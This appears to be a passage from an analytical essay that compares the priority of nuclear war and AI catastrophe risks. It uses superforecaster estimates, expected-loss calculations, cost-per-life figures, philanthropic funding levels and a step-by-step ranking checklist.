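A third option is to keep the range of forecasts instead of combining them into a single number. *Opinion Pooling*, a survey of these methods, includes this approach in its more general form, imprecise probabilities, which represent a group's opinion by more than one probability. The tournament's range for AI extinction would be 0.38% to 3%, so readers wouldn't mistake 1.07% for a figure that either group believed. For catastrophe, the nuclear range of 4% to 8% lies entirely inside the AI range of 2.13% to 12%, so neither risk clearly ranks higher. For extinction, AI ranks higher unless the superforecasters are right about AI and the nuclear experts are right about nuclear weapons. But someone dividing one budget between the two risks still has to decide how much weight to give each end of the range.

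## How should estimates be turned into priorities?

Under the superforecasters' estimates, either nuclear war or AI can have the greater expected loss, depending on how many people would die in a catastrophe that humanity survives and how much future generations count. But the next dollar isn't always best spent on the risk with the greater expected loss, because some dangers are easier to reduce than others and some already receive far more money.

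### Expected loss on the superforecasters' figures

In the 2022 tournament, the superforecasters' median estimates for 2100 were 4% for a nuclear catastrophe and 0.074% for extinction from nuclear weapons. For AI, they were 2.13% for catastrophe and 0.38% for extinction. Subtracting extinction from catastrophe leaves a 3.926% chance of a nuclear catastrophe that humanity survives and a 1.75% chance of such an AI catastrophe.

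Let f be the average share of humanity killed in a catastrophe short of extinction. Extinction kills everyone, so the expected losses, as shares of humanity, are:

- Nuclear war: 0.03926f + 0.00074
- AI: 0.0175f + 0.0038

AI has the greater expected loss if f is below about 14%, and nuclear war does if f is higher. The table converts some values of f into lives, assuming a world population of eight billion.

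| Average share killed (f) | Nuclear war: expected deaths | AI: expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 37 million | 44 million |
| 14% | 50 million | 50 million |
| 25% | 84 million | 65 million |
| 50% | 163 million | 100 million |

The tournament's threshold means f can't be below 10%, so AI ranks above nuclear war only for a narrow range of values of f. A war between the United States and Russia could fall within that range or far above it, depending on how severe the nuclear winter was.

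The two risks could also differ in the share of humanity they kill. If nuclear catastrophes killed 25% on average, AI catastrophes would have to kill about 39% to match them.

Subtracting the median extinction forecast from the median catastrophe forecast is a simplification. Suppose three forecasters give catastrophe 1%, 2% and 6%, and extinction 0.9%, 0% and 0.5%, respectively. The difference between the medians is 1.5 percentage points, but the median of the forecasters' individual differences is 2 points. The method also assumes that any extinction would kill a tenth of humanity within five years, which leaves out a slow decline. Medians also don't reflect how high the highest forecasts are, which matters for an expected loss.

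The crossover point is also sensitive to small changes in the estimates. If the chance of a nuclear catastrophe were 3% instead of 4%, the crossover would move from 14% to 26%. With the specialists' medians, AI has the greater expected loss at every value of f, so there is no crossover. The Forecasting Research Institute found the two groups about equally accurate on short-run questions, so short-run accuracy is not a reason to use only the superforecasters' figures.

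### Adding future generations

These sums count only people alive at the time. To include future generations, let V be their total value as a multiple of the value of everyone now alive. The loss from extinction is then 1 + V instead of 1, and AI has the greater expected loss whenever 1 + V is more than about 7.1 times f.

If f is 50%, AI ranks above nuclear war once V passes about 2.6. Even if f were close to 100%, a V of about 6 would be enough to put AI first. So on these figures, anyone who thinks losing all future generations would be at least seven times as bad as the deaths of everyone alive should rank AI first. As V grows, the ratio between the two expected losses approaches the ratio between the two extinction estimates, which is about five to one. Bostrom's figure of 10,000 trillion future lives makes V more than a million.

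This assumes that humanity fully recovers from anything short of extinction. If about 8% of the nuclear catastrophes that people survived permanently ruined humanity's prospects, and no such AI catastrophes did, nuclear war would rank equal with AI catastrophe however large V was. *Nuclear weapons*, a guide from the careers-advice non-profit 80,000 Hours, considers several ways nuclear war might do such lasting damage, such as a weakened society falling to a later pandemic. Its guess is that these indirect effects are no more likely to cause an existential catastrophe than the war's direct effects are, and it puts the total existential risk from nuclear war at about 0.01%.

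That is well below the superforecasters' 0.074% for extinction alone. The guide also quotes Luke Oman, a nuclear winter researcher, who put the chance that even a severe nuclear winter would kill everyone at between one in 10,000 and one in 100,000. If these lower figures are right, AI ranks further above nuclear war for anyone who gives future generations a lot of weight. Counting AI takeovers that people survive would widen the gap further, since extinction estimates leave them out.

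### What the next dollar can change

The marginal benefit of a project is what an extra unit of effort achieves:

marginal benefit = (reduction in probability × loss averted) ÷ cost

Williams and colleagues collected most of the figures in this formula for two nuclear policies. One is a crisis communications network, a secure link between the leaders of all nuclear-armed states that would keep working after physical damage or a cyberattack. The other is "failsafe reviews", in which each of those states looks for ways its weapons could be used by accident or mistake and plans how to prevent this. Participants estimated how far each policy would cut the risk of a nuclear catastrophe before 2045, and how much $500 million would raise the chance that governments adopt it.

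The last two columns of the table multiply those medians together. They assume that a catastrophe kills exactly 10 million people, the survey's minimum.

| Policy and group | Rise in chance of adoption | Cut in risk if adopted | Chance of catastrophe | Expected lives saved | Cost per life |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network, experts | 10 points | 25% | 5% | 12,500 | $40,000 |
| Network, superforecasters | 8 points | 15% | 1% | 1,200 | $417,000 |
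| Reviews, experts | 15 points | 20% | 5% | 15,000 | $33,000 |
| Reviews, superforecasters | 3 points | 10% | 1% | 300 | $1.7 million |

The costs per life are rough estimates and could be much too high. If the average catastrophe killed 100 million people, each cost would be a tenth of the figure shown. The two groups disagree more about the value of the reviews (a factor of 50) than about the risk (a factor of five), because the superforecasters were more pessimistic at every step.

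No comparable survey covers AI policies, but the formula can show what an AI project would have to achieve. To match the 12,500 lives that experts estimated the network would save, $500 million would have to lower the chance of human extinction from AI by about one in 640,000. That would cut the superforecasters' estimate of 0.38% by only one part in 2,400. Nobody knows whether the next $500 million of AI safety work would reduce the risk by that much, by a hundred times more, or not at all.

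Some critics think money spent on AI takeover scenarios would do more good elsewhere. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) sets out one argument that AI can threaten humanity's existence only through human frailty, so reducing the relevant frailties would reduce the threat. Since there are other good reasons to reduce them, the argument goes, there is little need to spend much on scenarios in which AI takes over. The paper acknowledges that this last step is open to debate. It looks weak, because even if the threat depends on human frailty, reducing that frailty may not be the cheapest way to reduce the threat.

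The tournament's participants seem to have distinguished total risk from marginal benefit. Hadshar reports that both superforecasters and experts would have given AI the largest share of an extra $10,000, and also of the time of 100 new researchers. But when asked to divide $50 billion as if nobody were yet spending anything on these risks, the superforecasters gave nuclear war the most in their final answers. They may have thought that nuclear war deserved more money in total but that AI was further short of what it deserved. They gave these answers in 2022, and spending has changed a great deal since.

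### Who already pays for what

Neglect matters because donors tend to fund the best projects first, so an extra dollar usually achieves less in a crowded field. 80,000 Hours' *The public is more concerned about AI causing extinction than we thought* gives neglect as one reason why its list of pressing problems differs from the public's.

AI safety is much less neglected than it was. Coefficient Giving, the foundation formerly called Open Philanthropy, committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and building up the field in 2024, and $351 million in 2025. It expects to commit more than $1 billion in 2026, according to its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*. The estimates for individual funders in Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) add up to about $570 million for 2025 and $1.85 billion for 2026. Many of the estimates are best guesses, and the totals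 count some money twice because funders give to one another.

Philanthropists give far less to preventing nuclear war than to work on AI. 80,000 Hours puts the nuclear total at about $30 million a year, down from around $50 million before the MacArthur Foundation, once the largest donor, left the field. Coefficient Giving committed more than ten times that annual total to AI in August 2026 alone. Carnegie Corporation of New York's *$8.2 Million in Grants to Reduce Nuclear Dangers* (2026) announced awards to twenty organisations in January 2026. Longview Philanthropy's *Nuclear Weapons Policy Fund* describes a group of donors whose call for proposals drew nearly 500 applications. The donors considered more than $68 million of the proposed work promising but awarded $5.4 million.

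The nuclear guide's comparison of how neglected the two risks are is now out of date. It judged nuclear risk probably less neglected than AI risk at a time when philanthropists spent at least $50 million a year on AI. If Manifund's estimates are roughly right, donors now give about sixty times as much to AI safety as to nuclear risk.

80,000 Hours guesses that governments spend about $10 billion a year on reducing nuclear risk, mostly on counter-terrorism and on stopping more countries from getting nuclear weapons. It treats this as equivalent to about $1 billion of well-targeted work, but says it is extremely uncertain. Manifund's list leaves out safety spending by governments and AI companies, so a full comparison isn't possible.

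Spending on the weapons themselves is much larger. ExchangeMonitor's *U.S., other powers increased spending on nuclear weapons in 2025* (2026) reports a campaign group's estimate of $118.8 billion. Supporters of deterrence would count some of that as preventing war, while the campaigners think it adds to the danger. Treating the whole sum as risk reduction would therefore be misleading.

Donors can also have good reasons to leave a field. Persbo and Seyle (2025), in *Reclaiming Relevance*, report that 75 foundations made grants in international security in 1984, but only 25 did in 1994. When MacArthur announced its exit in 2021, its board said the foundation could no longer realistically meet its 2025 goals for weapons-usable nuclear material. Low funding can therefore mean that good projects lack money, that donors doubt the projects would work, or both.

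Priorities also depend on whether a field is short of money or people. Coefficient Giving says that staff time is the main limit on its own work and that AI safety has more promising projects than people to do them. The nuclear donors turned down promising work for lack of money. If both descriptions are accurate, an extra donation may do more good in the nuclear field, and an extra skilled worker may do more good in AI. Both descriptions should be treated with some caution because they come from organisations that want to attract donors or staff.

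AI's advantage in funding may also grow. TNW, a technology news site, reports a projection that the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's founders and employees have about $370 billion between them for philanthropy. Paying out a tenth each year would come to $37 billion, though only part would go to AI safety. TNW points out that funding for independent scrutiny of AI companies would then depend on those companies' value.

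Some economists think current spending on AI risk is far too low. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, calculates that avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth about $100,000 per person, more than a year's GDP per person. If the danger falls within the next two decades, that could justify spending 5% of GDP a year, provided the spending works well enough. Most of the scenarios Jones modelled justified spending at least 1% of GDP a year, roughly $300 billion in the United States, even without placing any value on future generations. But the same reasoning also supports spending much more to reduce the risk of nuclear war, because a death in a nuclear war counts just as much.

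### Which influences deserve weight?

Dread, novelty, perceived control and group identity affect how people rank the risks, but they don't all deserve the same weight in a decision.

People may feel more dread about more severe catastrophes, but an expected loss already includes the deaths, so giving extra weight to dread would count them twice. Dread is more useful when it draws attention to harm that the death toll leaves out, such as the misery of people who live through years of famine.

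Novelty can justify research even when the newer risk looks like the worse investment. Suppose a donor has $100 million and nuclear projects would save 1,000 lives per million dollars. AI projects have a 10% chance of saving 5,000 lives per million and otherwise save nobody, so they save 500 on average. Spending everything on nuclear projects would save 100,000 lives. If the donor instead spends $10 million on a study that shows whether the AI projects work, then gives the remaining $90 million to the better option, the expected total rises to 126,000. The numbers are invented, and a real study would seldom give such a clear answer. Novelty is a reason to study AI, but that doesn't make it a reason to believe AI is more dangerous.

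How much control people feel over a risk may reflect how tractable it is, but only if they are thinking about whether anyone can prevent the harm. Many feel helpless about nuclear war, yet the median expert in Williams and colleagues' survey thought that six feasible policies would together halve the risk, and the superforecasters expected a 42% cut. Feelings of control can also hide differences between the technologies. In lecture slides, Jones describes nuclear weapons as manageable because they are so rare, and contrasts them with AI that could help a malicious user design a lethal virus. If that contrast is right, methods that have limited nuclear weapons may not work for AI.

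Group loyalty is harder to defend as a basis for priorities. A friend who has studied AI may be worth listening to because of that knowledge, but an opponent who has studied it as carefully deserves the same hearing. A group's values can reasonably affect how much its members care about future generations or about deaths in their own country, but they don't change the probability of a nuclear war by 2100.

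### Slovic, Sunstein and the role of experts

Slovic and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein disagree about how far policy should follow public feeling.

Slovic argues that the public's idea of risk is richer than the experts'. Ordinary people often get the facts wrong, but they also care about who bears a risk, whether those people agreed to it, and how it affects future generations, all of which a count of expected deaths leaves out. Slovic adds that even choosing how to measure risk involves a value judgement. Coal mining in the United States, for example, once became safer per tonne of coal but more dangerous per miner, so an owner and a miner could disagree about whether the industry had become safer without either being mistaken. Choosing whether to rank risks by expected deaths or by the chance of extinction involves a similar judgement, and it can decide whether nuclear war or AI comes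 first.

Sunstein, reviewing Slovic's collected papers in 2002, replied that much of what looks like richness in public judgments of risk is ordinary error. People rely on the availability heuristic and pay little attention to probability when their feelings are strong. They also often overlook the benefits of a risky activity and the new dangers a precaution can create. Sunstein would have specialists estimate the harm a policy prevents and compare it with the cost. He would still consider public values that people hold after reflection, but would not direct public money according to fears based on factual mistakes.

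Friedman found that unfairness and responsibility predict people's spending priorities better than harm does, which supports Slovic as long as their answers express considered values. The history of nuclear funding gives Sunstein some support. Williams and colleagues cite polls in which the share of Americans who thought a nuclear war likely within ten years rose from 34% in February 2022 to 67% two years later. Philanthropic funding fell over roughly the same period. Persbo and Seyle see a cycle of panic and neglect in attitudes to nuclear risk, and say their own field was alarmist when the war in Ukraine began.

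Cost-benefit analysis of AI depends on probabilities that nobody can check. *The Economics of p(doom)* models how much extinction risk a planner who cares about everyone's welfare should accept in return for AI that raises economic growth to 30% a year. With moderate risk aversion and a 3% discount rate, the planner should accept at most 0.28% if the danger comes all at once when AI takes over. The superforecasters' median of 0.38% is above that limit, but the median was only 0.088% among the fifth of them who best predicted other people's forecasts. The tournament's forecasts run to 2100 and don't match the model exactly, but a planner could still approve or reject the technology depending on which superforecasters they believed.

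In Scientific American, Michael Vermeer opposes shutting AI development down as a precaution, because people care about its benefits and the danger is highly uncertain. In the model discussed above, even enormous benefits justify only a very small risk, so the existence of benefits doesn't by itself show that a shutdown would be wrong. Vermeer does support investment in AI safety research, partly because it would also reduce smaller and more certain harms.

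It is sensible for specialists to estimate the probabilities and for the public to decide which losses matter most. But the estimated ranges for nuclear war and AI catastrophe are so wide that specialists can seldom tell the public which risk to put first. It is more useful for them to show how the ranking depends on what people value.

### When the two risks are partly one

An AI catastrophe could happen through a nuclear war. Militaries might use AI to interpret warnings, choose targets or advise commanders, and a mistake could lead to a launch. Competition over AI could also worsen rivalry between nuclear powers and make war more likely, even if no AI system malfunctioned.

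AI could also make nuclear war less likely. Founders Pledge, a charity that advises entrepreneurs on giving, expects that machine learning could strengthen or undermine strategic stability, depending on how states use it. 80,000 Hours suggests that better early warning would give leaders more time and information, but that better sensors might let an attacker find and destroy an opponent's weapons in a first strike. One version of that danger is that missile submarines become easier to detect, but the median respondent in Williams and colleagues' survey said this would not change their forecast.

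The superforecasters' median estimates are 4% for nuclear catastrophe and 2.13% for AI catastrophe, which add up to 6.13%. If half a percentage point of each refers to the same event, a nuclear war that AI helped to cause, the chance of at least one catastrophe is closer to 5.6%. Counting such wars only as AI catastrophes would lower the nuclear figure to 3.5%, which is still above AI's 2.13%. With this way of counting, AI would rank first only if it helped to cause nearly half of the nuclear risk.

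Some projects can reduce both risks, though their benefit should count only once. Having fewer warheads would reduce the damage from an ordinary war and leave fewer for a hostile AI system to use. Talks between rival powers might prevent a crisis over either technology. Founders Pledge reports that unofficial talks involving the United States receive only $1 million to $4 million a year from philanthropists. Founders Pledge helps fund these talks, so it isn't a neutral judge of their value, but the sum is tiny compared with the totals for AI safety. A donor who can't decide which risk is greater can avoid much of the need to choose by funding such work.

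### How to check your own ranking

1. Write down the event and the date, such as the deaths of more than 10% of humanity within five years, before 2100. Use the same wording for nuclear war and AI.
2. Give each a probability, then do the same for extinction. Write each answer as a percentage and as "1 in X". If one of them looks wrong, revise it.
3. Estimate the average share of humanity killed in a catastrophe that people survive, and decide how many times worse extinction would be because of the future it prevents. Use these to calculate the two expected losses.
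4. Replace each number with the lowest and highest you could defend. If the order changes, treat the two risks as roughly tied.
5. Choose something specific you could do with your money, time or vote. Estimate how far it would lower each probability, taking account of what others already spend, and compare the benefits per dollar or hour.
6. Look for events you have counted under both headings, and count them once.
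7. Find a well-informed person outside your own circle who ranks the risks the other way, and identify the number on which you differ most. If your only reason for your own number is that the danger feels frightening or strange, or that your friends agree with you, go back to step 2.
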